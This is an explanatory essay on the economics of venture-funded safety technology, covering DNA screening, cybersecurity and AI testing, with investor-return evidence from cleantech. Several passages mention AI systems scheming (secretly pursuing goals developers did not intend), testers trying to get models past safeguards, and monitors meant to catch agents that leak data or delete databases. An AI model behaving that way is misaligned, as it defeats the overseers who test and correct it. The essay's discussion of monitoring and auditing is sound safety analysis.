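# Venture-backed companies as a vehicle for safety technology, and how they fail

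## How venture capital works and what counts as safety technology

Venture capital is money that outside investors pool in a fund, whose managers buy stakes in young companies and must later sell them at a profit. It paid for the early growth of Google, Amazon and Genentech. Safety technology is valuable mainly because it prevents harm, and much of that value goes to people who never buy it. When a supplier of synthetic DNA refuses an order for part of a dangerous virus, the people who escape an outbreak are not its customers. Economists call this kind of benefit an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to people who are not party to a sale.

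Whether venture-backed companies can develop and maintain safety technology depends partly on how venture funds work, when fund managers have to sell, and who votes on the sale.

### From investor to exit

A venture fund is usually a limited partnership that lasts ten years, with an optional extension of a year or two, according to the yearbook of NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture firms. The outside investors are mostly institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds. They have no say in day-to-day decisions, which the venture firm makes.

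Suppose a pension fund commits one dollar to a venture capital fund. The venture fund's managers call for the money in instalments, typically over the first three to five years, as they find companies to invest in. They usually charge 2 per cent of the committed sum every year for salaries, offices and lawyers, so some of the dollar never reaches a company. Over ten years the fees could come to 20 cents, although some funds reduce them towards the end.

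The rest of the money buys shares in startups. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) puts the usual portfolio at ten to twenty startups, with managers buying shares in the fund's first five years and selling them in the last five. Startups receive their money in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product and the first engineers. A Series A round follows when the company has a product on the market and some sign of demand. Series B and C rounds pay for expansion, and later rounds go to established companies that have not yet listed on a stock market.

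Splitting the money into rounds lets investors fund projects that would not be worth funding all at once. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000. Funding it outright loses $10 on average. But suppose investors can run a trial first, with a one in ten chance of going well. If it does, the project's chance of success rises to 10 per cent, and the project is worth $890 more than it costs. The trial is therefore worth running if it costs less than $89. Funding in rounds favours products whose prospects investors can judge from a small early test. A few months of sales will show whether customers like a piece of software, but may show very little about whether a safeguard would stop an attack that comes once in twenty years.

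Kerr and his co-authors found that about 55 per cent of American startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss for investors, while the 6 per cent that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. They had to estimate the value of many unreported sales, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions. Skilled investors could not tell the winners in advance either. At one large and successful firm, the scores that partners gave companies at the first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. Because managers cannot pick the winners, they need every company in the portfolio to have some chance of becoming one. Gaddy and colleagues describe them as looking for payoffs of ten to a hundred times the money invested.

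A fund gets its money back through an exit, which is the sale of a company or its listing on a stock market. NVCA counted 1,463 exits in the United States in 2025, of which 1,396 were mergers or acquisitions and 49 were listings. A company that exits is therefore far more likely to be acquired than listed, although the listings were worth almost as much in total ($105.2 billion) as the acquisitions with disclosed prices ($109.0 billion). Only 13.8 per cent of the acquisitions had a disclosed price, and NVCA suspects that most of the rest were distressed sales or purchases made to hire the staff.

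The outside investors first get back what they put in, and then usually a return of about 8 per cent a year, before the managers take their share of the profit, typically 20 per cent. In NVCA's example, a fund turns $100 million into $300 million. The managers receive about $40 million and the investors about $260 million, or $2.60 for each dollar invested. Few funds do so well, and the average fund's returns roughly equal the stock market's.

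A ten-year fund can reach the end of its planned life before a seed investment reaches an exit. Carta's *VC-Backed Founders Are Signing Up for a Decade or More* gives the median age of companies at each round in 2025 as 1.3 years at seed, 2.8 at Series A, 4.7 at Series B, 6.2 at Series C and 8.3 at Series D. If a fund invested in a typical company's seed round in the fund's third year, the company would only be at about Series D when the ten years ended. Managers now routinely extend funds, and some investors hold stakes in funds that are 15 to 20 years old. MSCI's *Private markets holding onto assets for longer* (2026) puts the average age of the venture investments that funds still held at almost six years in late 2025, up from about two in 2000.

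So the deadline has softened, but mainly for companies that might still become very large. Gaddy and colleagues wrote in 2016 that managers were likely to write off a company that could not exit within three to five years of a major round. Rohit Mittal, a founder and investor whom NVCA quotes, describes startups that raised $3–4 million, built a real product, reached $300,000–500,000 in yearly revenue and then lost their investors' interest. "These aren't bad businesses, they're just wrong cap tables," he says (a cap table lists who owns what). A safety company could lose its investors' interest in the same way, even while doing what its founders set out to do.

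Money for new investments is plentiful but very unevenly spread. American venture investment totalled $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with 82.7 per cent going to AI companies, according to the quarterly *Venture Monitor* (NVCA, 2026). Exits remain scarce, and only 18 companies went public in the third quarter. Life sciences, the sector closest to biosecurity, received 11.6 per cent of venture money in 2025, its lowest share on record, although the amount, $37.3 billion, was normal for recent years.

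### Who owns the company and who can sell it

Founders give investors part of the company in exchange for funding. If investors put $10 million into a company valued at $40 million before the investment, it is then worth $50 million and they own 20 per cent. In each round the company issues new shares, which reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own (dilution). In an illustration from NVCA, a founder's stake falls from 100 per cent to 70 after the seed round, 50 after Series A and 35 after Series B. Early investors are diluted too. Gaddy and colleagues say that lead Series A investors typically hold less than 15 per cent at exit, and they assume 12 per cent in their own estimates. A 12 per cent stake brings in $24 million if the company sells for $200 million.

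Founders and employees hold common stock, while funds hold preferred stock, whose owners are paid first when the company is sold. NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter that lawyers adapt for individual deals, includes an example with 100 preferred shares, each entitled to at least $1, and 100 common shares. If a buyer pays $150, the preferred holders get $100 and the common holders get $50, even though each group owns half the shares. At $100, the common holders would get nothing, and the two groups would split the price equally only at $200 or more. Founders and investors can therefore have opposite views of the same offer. The rule applies to mergers and to the sale or exclusive licence of substantially all of a company's assets.

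Under the Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, the law that NVCA's model charter assumes, a company's board must ordinarily approve the merger agreement for a sale and declare it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then adopt it. Investors have a say in both decisions. Under the model charter, preferred holders elect their own directors, whom only they can remove without cause, and vote on other matters as if they had converted their shares into common stock.

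Preferred holders usually also have vetoes. One company's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* makes any merger or material change in the company's principal business void without their consent. Such a clause lets investors stop founders from either abandoning a safety product or taking one up. A veto alone does not let investors force a sale. They need enough directors and votes to do that, which they tend to gain over time as the founders' stake is diluted.

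None of these rules gives a vote to the people a safety product protects. Founders can form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit.

### Three fields of safety technology

Biosecurity means preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous pathogens, natural or engineered. One biosecurity product is software that screens DNA orders. Laboratories send a genetic sequence to a firm, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. The software compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. When it finds a close match, staff check who the customer is and what the DNA is for before shipping the order. The DNA firm bears the cost and the delay, while nearly all of the benefit goes to the public.

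In cybersecurity, by contrast, the buyer is the main party protected. A company installs software that monitors other programs and blocks any that behave like an attack, such as one that encrypts thousands of files in a minute. This also helps protect others, because attackers often use one victim's machines or passwords to reach the next.

Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware by testing, by examining the model's internals, or by technical proof of how someone ran it. In the simplest case, outside testers check whether a model can do tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, try to persuade it to bypass its safeguards, and report their findings to the developer, a government or the public. The developer often pays the testers, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

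In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston uses cybersecurity as a model for other safety technology. He founded the Safe AI Fund, which invests in safety startups, and he argues that a $300 billion security industry made the internet economy possible by making it trustworthy. His examples include Lucid Computing, which offers cryptographic assurance of where an AI computation takes place, and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents. These companies are evidence that safety startups exist and can raise money, but Ralston gives no figures for their revenue or returns, and his own fund has a stake in them. The cybersecurity analogy is also weaker where the buyer is not the one at risk, as with DNA screening. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI systems and ubiquitous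 surveillance.

### Other ways to pay for it

Grants suit early research because funders take no shares and require no exit, but a grant normally covers only one project. A government contract brings revenue without changing who owns the company. If the government accounts for most of the demand, though, the company's future depends on one budget. Nonprofits have no shareholders to repay, but they also cannot raise money by selling shares, so they depend on donors, grants and fees. A company can also grow on what its customers pay, with the founders keeping control, if it has something to sell early and can accept slower growth.

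Gaddy and colleagues wanted clean energy to draw on a mixture of these, with larger public research budgets, shared laboratories and "patient capital" from investors who would accept long delays. They also warned that the first factories would need further money. Their case against venture capital rested largely on the cost of those factories and on thin margins in fuel and power markets. A company that builds pathogen detectors may face similar costs for hardware and trials. A team that tests AI models needs no factory, so if venture capital is wrong for it, the most likely reason is that it's unclear who would pay for the testing.

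### Four ways of failing

For a safety technology company, failure here means that the protection ends or never arrives. Investors can still do well out of it.

A company may find no adequate market, because the people it protects do not pay and those who could pay gain too little from it. It may undergo mission drift, gradually moving from its stated purpose to work that pays better. A larger company may buy it and then close the product, absorb it or keep it for internal use. It may also turn to military, hacking or surveillance buyers, which is easy when the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The lack of a market can lead to any of the other three outcomes, since a company short of revenue has to change its work, find a richer customer or sell itself.

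The evidence on these questions comes in several kinds, which measure different things. Economic theory predicts where trouble should arise but not how often. Return data show what investors got back, but investors can profit from a product that protects nobody. Experiments that randomly assign grants or auditors come closest to showing cause and effect, though a result from one industry may not hold in another. Sales and contracts show who buys. Company histories help explain how a firm changed course, but people tend to write up the dramatic cases, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Legal analysis can establish what a board is allowed to do, but not what it will do under pressure.

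Clean energy and defence have longer records than any of the three safety fields, so they can fill some of the gaps in the evidence. Like safety technology, clean energy benefits people who do not pay for it, but much of it competes on price with ordinary fuel and electricity. Defence startups, like many in biosecurity, depend on governments as customers, but defence ministries have large budgets every year, while biosecurity spending tends to rise after an outbreak and then fall.

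## What economic theory predicts

### Private and social value

A customer buys a safety product when the loss it would spare them, *b*, exceeds the price. Society gains when *b* plus the loss the product would spare everyone else, *e*, exceeds the cost of supplying it, *c*. A vendor has to charge at least *c* to survive, so when *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *e*, nobody buys the product even though society would gain from it.

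Suppose that screening orders would cost a hypothetical DNA supplier $2 million a year in software, staff and delays. It would save the supplier $0.2 million a year, perhaps in legal trouble and bad publicity, and save society $50 million a year in total. Screening would therefore leave society $48 million a year better off but the supplier $1.8 million a year worse off, and a rival that did not screen could undercut the supplier's prices. The supplier would not screen, and a startup selling screening software would not make the sale.

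The people who benefit could in theory make up the difference, but the benefit is only about 17 cents a year for each of 300 million people. That is too little for anyone to organise a collection, and each person would do better to let the others pay. The remaining options are a subsidy, a rule or liability, and any of them will work if it is worth at least $1.8 million a year to the supplier. A government could pay the supplier that amount. It could also let only suppliers that screen sell to publicly funded laboratories, which would work if losing those customers would cost the supplier more than screening does. Or courts could make suppliers pay for the harm their products cause. Courts would need to shift only about 4 per cent of the outside loss onto the supplier.

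Liability works less well for rare disasters. Suppose the $50 million is the average yearly cost of an outbreak that has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, and the supplier has $100 million in assets. A court cannot collect more than the supplier has, so the supplier's expected bill is at most 0.5 per cent of $100 million, or $0.5 million a year, and it still won't screen. The government would have to add a rule or compulsory insurance.

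In cybersecurity the buyer gets more of the benefit, but still not all of it. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian on attacks that flood a website with traffic from hijacked computers. People might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed that the cost should fall on the operators of the networks the traffic comes from. They could then press their users to install defences, or supply the defences themselves.

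Anderson also describes a case in which making banks liable seems to have reduced fraud. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks there grew careless until epidemics of fraud hit them. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, but a comparison of four countries cannot rule out other causes.

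A security company can do well with a feature that protects both its customer and other people, but it has little reason to build one that protects only other people.

### The size and speed a fund needs

Some products that customers would buy are still too small for a venture fund. A $200 million fund that aims to triple its money needs to return $600 million. If it holds 12 per cent of each company at exit, as Gaddy and colleagues assumed, its companies must be worth a combined $5 billion ($600 million divided by 0.12).

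Suppose one of a fund's companies has a sound safety product and $30 million in yearly revenue, and a buyer pays six times revenue, or $180 million. The fund receives $21.6 million. If it invested $4 million, it has made more than five times its money. But it would need 28 such sales to reach its target, which is more companies than a typical fund owns, so its managers will look for companies that could be worth billions. At six times revenue, a company worth $2.5 billion needs about $417 million in yearly revenue. A screening vendor that charged each DNA supplier $2 million a year would need more than 200 of them as customers.

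The result depends heavily on fund size. A $20 million fund with the same target and the same 12 per cent stakes needs companies worth only $500 million in total. The sale that barely mattered to the larger fund would return all of the smaller fund's money.

The annual return also depends on how long the investment takes to pay out. If an investment returns *M* times the money after *n* years, the annual return is *M*^(1/*n*) − 1. A return of 2.4 times the money is about 19 per cent a year over five years but only 9 per cent over ten, barely above the 8 per cent that outside investors usually receive first. To earn 19 per cent a year for ten years, the investment would have to return almost 5.8 times the money. Slow sales are a particular problem for companies whose customers are waiting for a new rule, a field trial or a government budget, as slow factory construction was for clean energy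 companies.

A large fund might still back a company whose market depends on a law that does not yet exist. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a government will make screening compulsory and that the leading vendor will then be worth $5 billion. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. A 12 per cent stake in that vendor has an expected value of $60 million, nearly three times what the fund would get from the sound $180 million company. The fund would therefore prefer the vendor that will probably fail, even if the smaller company would have kept protecting people for years.

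### Buyers who cannot judge quality

These examples assume that customers know how much loss a product will prevent, but buyers of security products often have no idea. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what can happen when sellers know a product's quality and buyers do not.

In Akerlof's model, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at a single price, *p*. Only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. The average car for sale is therefore worth one and a half times *p*/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of *p*, which is less than its price. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold.

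Anderson used a simple model of a used-car market to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. In the model, there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will pay $2,000, but at that price only the owners of bad cars will sell. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and the good cars disappear from the market. Anderson and Moore, in a survey of the economics of information security, add that developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code, because most users cannot tell good security from bad. The person who chooses a product also may not suffer if it fails. Anderson describes managers who knowingly buy poor products from well-known suppliers because they are then less likely to be fired when something goes wrong.

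Sometimes even the vendor does not know how secure its software is. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) calls this worse than a market for lemons. It is worse for investment, because a vendor that cannot show its product has improved cannot charge more for it. Trade does not necessarily suffer more, since Akerlof noted that if buyers and sellers make the same guess about each car, the cars still sell at a price that reflects their expected quality.

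This problem is especially severe for products that guard against rare events. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, a useless safeguard has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without a visible failure. A venture fund could therefore sell its stake before anyone knew whether the product worked.

Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee from a startup is worth little if the startup could not pay for a serious breach. A brand takes years to build, which gives established companies an advantage and gives startups a reason to sell themselves to one. Anderson and Moore discuss Rainer Böhme's proposal for tradable contracts in pairs. One contract pays out if nobody finds a flaw in a program by a certain date, and the other pays out if somebody does. The contracts' prices would reflect traders' beliefs about the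 program's security. That could work for software that many people are trying to break, but it would be harder to arrange for a pathogen detector. For most safety products, the practical remedy is independent testing.

### Effort goes where it is measured

Investors have similar difficulty judging the companies they own. They can see revenue and customer numbers every month, but nobody can count the outbreaks a company has prevented.

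*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay someone who has several tasks when only some can be measured. In one example, the owner of a house being renovated can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail or the quality of their advice. For a fixed fee, the builder will do a reasonable amount of work and does not mind how they divide their hours. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends all their hours on speed.

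Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worthless without care, the best contract of the kind they studied (a fixed fee plus a bonus proportional to measured performance) has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. They thought this explained why home renovation contracts seldom reward timely completion. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

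The proof assumes that the unmeasured task is essential, that the two tasks compete for the same hours, and that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus. The paper also covers tasks that help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach pupils to think, paying teachers for good results in basic skills does less harm and may do good. Likewise, a safety company's work for paying customers may either help it protect everyone else or take time away from that.

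Founders and early employees own shares, which pay off when the company grows and sells at a high price. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, ownership can make strong incentives safer, because owners also bear the loss if they let their property deteriorate. A fast-food franchisee typically pays the chain no more than 10 per cent of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of a similar chain-owned restaurant usually gets no bonus tied to sales or profit. A franchisee who lets the restaurant run down therefore reduces the value of their own business. Similarly, the founders of a safety company have good reason to look after its reputation with customers. But protecting people who are not customers usually adds nothing to the sale price, so owning shares gives founders no financial reason to do it.

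One of their remedies is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong bonuses, and the rest to somebody on a more or less fixed wage. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. When it became a public benefit corporation in January, it made a similar division by setting up a product team separate from its researchers, and philanthropists still pay for some of the research (Apollo Research, 2026). But both teams belong to one company, so its managers can still move money and people from research to the product.

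### Checkers paid by the companies they check

Independent testing can solve the problem of hidden quality only if the testers are honest, and that depends partly on who pays them. Under the Orange Book, an American government standard for secure computer systems, the government evaluated the products it would rely on. Under ITSEC, the European equivalent, vendors paid commercial evaluators, and a later standard, the Common Criteria, kept that arrangement. Anderson argues that this encouraged vendors to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest.

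Evaluators needed official approval, and the threat of losing it was supposed to keep them strict. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and thought the system had worked satisfactorily in none of them. He partly blamed the lack of penalties for incompetent or dishonest evaluators. Because these were all disputed cases, they don't show how often evaluators were lax.

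Economists have studied the same conflict in credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays an agency to judge how risky it is. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models agencies that can understate risk to win business and issuers that can choose to buy only favourable ratings. Agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value, or when the agency has less to lose if caught. The paper predicts that both conditions are more common in a boom. In the model, two competing agencies can also serve investors worse than a single one, because issuers can shop around.

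Shopping around for testers could make an unsafe AI model much more likely to pass. Suppose each of three testing firms has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one firm has a 20 per cent chance of a pass. If it hires all three and publishes only the best result, its chance rises to 49 per cent, even though every tester is honest. Venture funds tend to back several rival startups in a promising field, which would give developers more testers to choose from.

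Scepticism only partly protects buyers. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models investors who know that issuers may be hiding bad ratings and allow for this in the price they pay. They still learn less about which projects are good than if all ratings were published, so some money goes to the wrong ones.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay the fee before the agency proposes a rating, and that every rating become public. The agency then cannot lose its fee by giving a bad rating, and the issuer cannot hide one. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits. It would bar lead auditors from holding direct financial stakes in the companies they audit, although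 it accepts both for-profit and nonprofit auditors. These rules address personal and financial ties, but a developer could comply with all of them and still try several auditors, unless it also had to publish every result.

The models show that payment by the client can distort results, but they don't show how large the distortion is in any particular industry. Economists have tested the effect in a field experiment with auditors.

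### The debate about for-profit AI safety

People who want more for-profit AI safety companies mostly cite access to capital, distribution and customer feedback. A few philanthropic funders pay for much of the nonprofit work, so a group they turn down has few other places to go, while a startup can approach dozens of investors. Startups can also offer shares to engineers who might otherwise join an AI developer. Ralston argues that safety will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone. He compares AI to air travel, which about five billion passengers a year trust because decades of work made it safe. The comparison is good evidence that people will use a dangerous technology once it is safe, but weaker evidence that a market can make it safe, because governments license pilots and certify aircraft.

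The argument from distribution is that companies find it easier to buy a product than to act on a research paper. A bank that wants to stop its AI agents from leaking customer data can pay for a monitoring tool, but if it had only a paper, it would have to build the tool itself. Governments may also be more willing to require a safeguard that is already on sale.

The argument about feedback is the most disputed of these. Supporters say that a company soon finds out if nobody wants its product, while researchers on grants can spend years on useless work as long as their funders like it. Critics reply that customers pay to solve their own problems, so sales don't show whether a product makes a catastrophe less likely. A company could keep getting better at making something that sells but does not help. Critics accept that nonprofits also bend their work to please funders, but argue that those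 funders usually want to make the world safer, while most customers want something else.

The critics are right that sales depend on *b*, the customer's avoided loss, and not on *e*, the loss that everyone else avoids. Sales could still be useful feedback if the two rise together, which will vary by product. In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, uses this as the test of whether a safety company is a good idea. By AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, he means systems that could competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. He supports companies for which improving the product for customers also makes such systems safer. He thinks other safety companies are harmful because their customers' demands lead them to do less useful work.

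Hobbhahn considers monitoring tools the most promising case. Many businesses will want to know when an AI agent leaks private information or deletes a database, and a good monitor for those failures might be adapted to catch an agent that is scheming. This argument assumes that lessons from common failures carry over to rare and more dangerous ones, and that future systems will resemble today's. He says people who reject the second assumption should not be persuaded by his argument. He also thinks that theoretical research and most work on AI governance belong outside companies that need to make a profit.

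Even a company that starts with a suitable product can get "pulled sideways", as he puts it. In one of his examples, a company sells safety tests to AI developers, who then ask for tests of what their models can do and for training tasks, which are more profitable to sell. In another, a company builds tools for the leading developers, finds too few of them to support a business, and turns to ordinary firms whose problems have little to do with extreme risks.

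Hobbhahn worries that a company could justify each of these steps to itself. Selling the practice tasks would help the company grow, which might increase its safety budget. Monitoring ordinary failures might teach its engineers to build better monitors in general. He thinks such arguments are sometimes correct, but that it is very hard to tell when, especially for people who want them to be correct.

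A reader who commented on the essay saw less of a problem, arguing that successful startups often change direction at least once. Founders should therefore first build whatever sells, the reader said, and return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. But the founders may not be free to return. Investors who backed the profitable product may veto the change, and many of the staff will have joined to work on that product.

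Hobbhahn and Ralston both have money at stake in this debate. Ralston's fund invested in Apollo Research's seed round. Hobbhahn does say he is not fully confident, and that the case for monitoring "has not yet been verified in practice".

### Which premises can be tested

Much of the disagreement is about facts. To find out whether today's products will help with later systems, researchers could run a monitor built for current coding agents, unchanged, on the next generation of models and count how many planted failures it catches. If it catches few, Hobbhahn's case for that product is much weaker. A good result would be less conclusive, because systems that can do months of research on their own may differ from next year's models in ways the test would miss.

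A monitoring company could test customer feedback in a similar way, by keeping a set of rare, severe failures that it never uses in development and checking whether the changes its customers request also improve performance on that set. If performance does not improve while sales rise, the critics are right about that company.

Measuring mission drift would require following all the safety startups founded in a given period, including the obscure ones, and recording what each was selling five years later. A list of well-known companies that abandoned their purpose cannot show how common drift is. A study would also need to follow nonprofits founded at the same time, since they can drift too. Even then, founders who choose venture capital may have been more interested in growth from the start, so a difference between the groups would not prove that the investors caused it.

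The argument from capital depends on whether venture money adds to safety work or just moves it from elsewhere. If most of a startup's researchers came from nonprofits that could not replace them, the gain is smaller than the size of the funding round suggests. Employment records could show whether this happened. Experiments could test whether buyers will pay more for a better safeguard after seeing independent test results, as the theory of hidden quality predicts.

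No experiment can settle how much a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe is worth compared with a large and certain reduction in everyday harm. Two people could agree on every fact about a company that stops thousands of data leaks a year but does nothing about scheming, and still disagree about whether it is a success.

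## Investor returns in clean energy and in social-purpose funds

Clean energy has been through a full cycle of venture investment, so researchers can compare what investors put in with what they got back. Two detailed studies found that investors did badly in the first boom, but they explain the poor returns differently. The difference matters for safety companies because each explanation implies that they need a different kind of help.

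### The first cleantech boom

Venture investment in cleantech rose from a few hundred million dollars a year to $1.75 billion in 2006 and more than $5 billion in 2008. Oil and gas had become much more expensive, governments were offering subsidies, and several solar companies had listed at high prices. Then the financial crisis made it hard to raise money, shale drilling brought down the price of natural gas, and Chinese factories flooded the market with cheap solar panels. Gaddy and colleagues estimate that venture firms put over $25 billion into cleantech between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it.

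The study compared what Series A investors had received by the end of 2014 from cleantech, software and medical technology companies that raised the round in those six years. Investors had put in similar sums at similar stages in all three sectors, but more than 90 per cent of the cleantech companies funded after 2007 failed to return even the Series A money.

Even with perfect foresight, investors would have done better in software than in cleantech. The ten most successful software companies returned 11.6 times the Series A investment, compared with 8.6 times for the ten best cleantech companies. The ten best medical companies returned only 4.2 times, but they sold for more in total, so fund managers would have earned about 20 per cent less from the cleantech companies than from the medical ones.

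Results differed enormously between types of cleantech company:

| Type of company | Examples | Returned per dollar of Series A money |
|---|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | Thin-film solar panels, biofuels | About 17 cents |
| Hardware integration | Electric cars with a charging network | 5 cents |
| Software | Analysis of household energy use | About $3.50 |
| Finance and deployment | Building solar farms with proven technology | About 25 cents |
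| Other | Energy audits, waste processing | About 20 cents |

Series A investors lost the most on companies developing new materials, over $600 million. Companies such as Nanosolar and Solyndra tried to replace silicon in solar panels with a thin film of other materials, but they could not match the scale of the silicon manufacturers. They had to build factories to find out whether they could compete. Funding in rounds works best when an early trial is cheap, but Gaddy and colleagues estimate that these trials cost about ten times as much as the equivalent test of a software company.

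Cleantech companies that raised a Series A round in 2010 returned 45 per cent a year as a group, the only good result for any year after 2007. The return was that high because the group included Nest Labs, which made a thermostat that adjusts itself to save energy and which Google bought for $3.2 billion in 2014. If Nest is counted as a software company instead, the group's return falls to minus 23 per cent a year. Over four years, a dollar would grow to $4.42 at the first rate and shrink to 35 cents at the second.

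New medicines are also slow and expensive to develop, but Gaddy and colleagues pointed out that cleantech, unlike medicine, had a shortage of companies willing to buy its startups. A large pharmaceutical company will often buy a startup whose drug has passed an important trial but isn't yet approved. The startup's investors get their money back, and the buyer pays for the remaining years of work. Energy companies rarely did this, and some were leaving the field. Shell announced in 2009 that it would stop investing in wind and solar, and BP left the solar business in 2011. A cleantech startup with a promising but unfinished product therefore had to keep raising money from investors whose funds were nearing the end of their terms.

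About 6 per cent of the medical startups found a buyer on favourable terms, compared with just under 4 per cent of the cleantech startups, a smaller difference than this account might suggest.

### How reliable the loss figures are

Gaddy and colleagues took their deal data from Crunchbase, a public database that relies partly on what companies and investors submit. About 23 per cent of the companies in it had disclosed a Series A round. When a company had not disclosed the size of the round, they used the median for its sector.

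The broad pattern does not depend on the study's assumption that Series A investors owned 12 per cent of each company at exit. If they owned 16 per cent, the highest figure the study considered, new materials returned at most 22 cents per dollar invested. If they owned 8 per cent, software still returned at least $2.30 per dollar.

The rule for deciding which companies had failed matters more. About 90 per cent of the venture-backed companies in the data had neither exited nor closed. Gaddy and colleagues counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without an exit or new funding, and excluded it if it had raised money more recently. They defend the three-year limit on the grounds that over 80 per cent of companies that exit or raise another round do so within three years of the last one. But a company that stopped raising money because its sales covered its costs would also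 count as worthless. An investor who needs an exit might agree, but a safety company would then be recorded as a loss while its product was still protecting people.

Leaving out the companies that were still raising money could also make a slow sector look worse than it was. Suppose that one of ten startups has succeeded, six have gone quiet and three are still raising money. The method excludes those three, so it gives a success rate of one in seven, or 14 per cent. If all three succeed later, the true rate is 40 per cent. Companies that raised a Series A round in 2011 had at most four years to exit before the study ended. Tesla is missing because its Series A round was in 2004. By the same method, its Series A investors had made about 26 times their money when it listed in 2010.

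Other choices made the results look better. When a buyer did not disclose the price, Gaddy and colleagues assumed that investors got their money back, although undisclosed sales are often failures. They also valued listed companies at the initial share price, so the biofuel company Kior, which listed in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in 2014, could count as a success for its early investors even though its technology never replaced much fuel.

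None of this is likely to turn the overall loss into a profit. The figures for single years are much less certain. The 2006 figure, for example, is based on ten cleantech companies, two of which returned the investors' money.

### Weak demand as a rival explanation

With six more years of data, van den Heuvel and Popp (2022) reached a different diagnosis in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, published in *Energy Economics* in 2023. They used Crunchbase records of 149,358 American startups founded between 2000 and 2020 in clean energy, electric vehicles, information technology or biotechnology. They argue that too few customers wanted clean energy products and that even successful companies had limited potential for high profits. They found no clear evidence that high capital needs or long timelines were the main problem.

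Capital needs do not seem to explain clean energy's poor record, because energy companies that needed less capital eventually did poorly too. Digital energy companies, which make products such as smart sensors and battery software, raised an average of $49.6 million between their Series A round and their exit, compared with $94.2 million for other clean energy companies. The digital companies did better at first, which fits what Gaddy and colleagues found. But among those that raised a Series A round after 2014, the exit rate fell to the low level of the rest of the sector. The share of digital energy startups that raised a Series A round also fell, from about a quarter of those founded in 2011 to little more than 5 per cent of those founded in 2016 and 2017. Biotechnology companies needed almost as much capital as non-digital energy companies and kept attracting it.

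Van den Heuvel and Popp then looked for signs that good energy companies were failing to get funding. If venture capital was scarce in energy, investors could have been very selective, and the few companies they funded should have done far better than the rest. Among startups founded from 2010 to 2016, venture-backed companies in both information technology and biotechnology were 36 percentage points more likely to exit than those without a Series A round. The gap was 3 points in non-digital energy and 12 in digital energy, and neither gap was statistically distinguishable from zero.

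This test cannot fully distinguish weak demand from long timelines. A company that needs fifteen years to develop its product would not have exited by 2021, even if customers were waiting for it. The test could also miss a shortage of money at later stages. If investors paid for prototypes but nobody paid for factories, the companies they chose would fail along with the rest. Van den Heuvel and Popp say they cannot rule out financial constraints.

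Their most direct evidence about demand comes from the January 2010 election in which the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won the late Democrat Ted Kennedy's Senate seat. The Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority, and with it most of their chance of passing a national limit on carbon emissions, so investors suddenly had less reason to expect demand for clean energy. Clean energy companies' share of the startups raising their first Series A round fell from 4.9 per cent in the nine months before Brown's victory to 3.7 per cent in the nine months after.

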